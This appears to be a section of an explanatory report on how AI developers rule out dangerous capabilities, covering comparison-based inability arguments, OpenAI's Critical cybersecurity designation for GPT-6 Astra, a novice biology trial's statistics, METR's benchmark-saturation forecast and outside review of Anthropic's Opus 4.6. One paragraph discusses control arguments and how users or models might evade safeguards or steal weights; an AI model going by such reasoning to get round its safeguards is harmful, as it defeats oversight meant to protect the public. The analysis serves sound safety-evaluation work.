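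Anthropic often assesses its less capable models by comparing them with a stronger one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic ruled out the AI research threshold because the model scored below Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This saves a lot of testing and is reasonable if the stronger model is below the threshold. But if the developer was wrong to rule out the threshold for the stronger model, the error carries over to every model it compares with that one. The weaker model must also be weaker at the dangerous skill itself, which lower general scores do not guarantee. Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor at biology tasks but slightly worse at helping experts, so which model is stronger can depend on the kind of evidence.

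### OpenAI's Critical designation for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical levels for cybersecurity. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High at launch. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. On August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

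OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) identified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI began the rollout two days later and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI's August statement resembles Anthropic's position on Opus 4. In both cases, the developer could not establish an upper bound and strengthened its controls without waiting for proof of danger. The September designation needed only a lower bound, because it was a finding that a model had reached a threshold. A convincing demonstration can provide that bound, and poor elicitation or untested domains can't overturn it, though a flawed test might. OpenAI made this finding 25 days after the August statement, whereas Anthropic released Opus 4 with the question still open.

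The first Critical model came about seven months after the first High one. This is some evidence about the gap between a warning level and a more dangerous one, which Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can predict. A developer that ran a major evaluation every three months would have had two chances to notice the change. But this is only one observation, and we can't tell from a precautionary High label when a model first reached that level.

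Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous without restrictions, its case for release has to become a control argument. Clymer and colleagues point out that this has the same structure as an inability argument, but claims that users and the model cannot evade the safeguards. Like an inability argument, it needs an upper bound, in this case on what attackers can do against the safeguards. A red team that finds no way around a refusal still doesn't know whether an untested prompt would work, just as an evaluator whose model fails every task doesn't know whether a different prompt would have led it to succeed. Control arguments also require the developer to keep the model's weights secure, because anyone who steals them can remove the restrictions.

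### A null result in a biology trial

Trials with people are one alternative to benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. The main outcome was completing a whole series of tasks, which 5.2% of novices with access to mid-2025 AI models did, compared with 6.6% of those without access.

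These percentages match four successes among 77 people and five among 76. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI cut the success rate to a fifth or nearly tripled it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.8. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

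The researchers also combined the results for individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate is a modest benefit, but the interval includes both some harm and a benefit of more than double. Small benefits can also compound across tasks. If each of three independent steps in a process became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole process would become 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

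The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make this laboratory work easy for novices, since about 95% of the people who used them still failed. Four of the 77 succeeded, which puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 11.5%. This limit is more useful as an upper bound than the comparison between the groups, but it applies only to those models and to novices like the participants, with similar time and support. Anthropic was releasing Opus 4.6 when the results appeared in February 2026, and nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

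### A forecast for 2027 and the proposed substitutes

In early 2026, a METR researcher, speaking personally and not for METR, forecast that if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models by mid-2027. The decisions about Opus 4.6 fit the forecast, since benchmarks were already unable to rule out one dangerous capability and the model had saturated its cyber tests. The forecast does not apply to weaker models, which may keep failing tests that the leading models pass.

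New benchmarks could extend the period, but at a rising cost. The researcher estimated that human attempts at the fifty 32-hour tasks in the earlier example could easily cost more than a million dollars. Evaluators could instead use unsolved problems, such as open questions in mathematics, whose answers can't be in the training data. Each problem works only until someone publishes a solution, so evaluators would have to test all the models they want to compare at the same time. Failure on an unsolved problem is also weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the model may be dangerous long before it can solve one.

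Trials with people measure something closer to the actual risk, but they take months. Surveys and expert forecasts are much faster. However, forecasters outside a company may know too little about its latest models, and outsiders have reason to distrust a developer's survey of its own staff. METR adds, based on its own randomised trials with software developers, that people may be wrong about how AI affects their work. It especially doubts that staff can judge how much a model they have barely used might improve with better elicitation. Its suggested improvements include more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1%. That option would let respondents actually rule a capability out, but it would not make their judgements more accurate.

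The METR researcher's deeper objection to all of these substitutes was that people look to them for reassurance. If models keep improving, some will eventually be dangerous, and an accurate evaluation of those models will not put a low upper bound on their capabilities. A developer that keeps changing methods until one gives a reassuring result could then wrongly rule out a dangerous capability. Choosing the method and the threshold before seeing the results would reduce that risk. Anthropic set thresholds in advance for Opus 4.6, but had to rely on other evidence once the model reached them.

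Outside assessors could check for this if they have access to internal evidence and enough independence to disagree. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 judgement is an early example. Anthropic shared its survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and results from internal monitoring. METR's findings were critical, and Anthropic made no redactions. But Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. METR wants to replace that with a right to remove only sensitive information.

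The review was also slow compared with the release schedule. METR began its official review on March 6, about a month after Opus 4.6 was released, and delivered the final versions on April 27. Its conclusions covered Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and METR noted that they did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, the company's next major advance.
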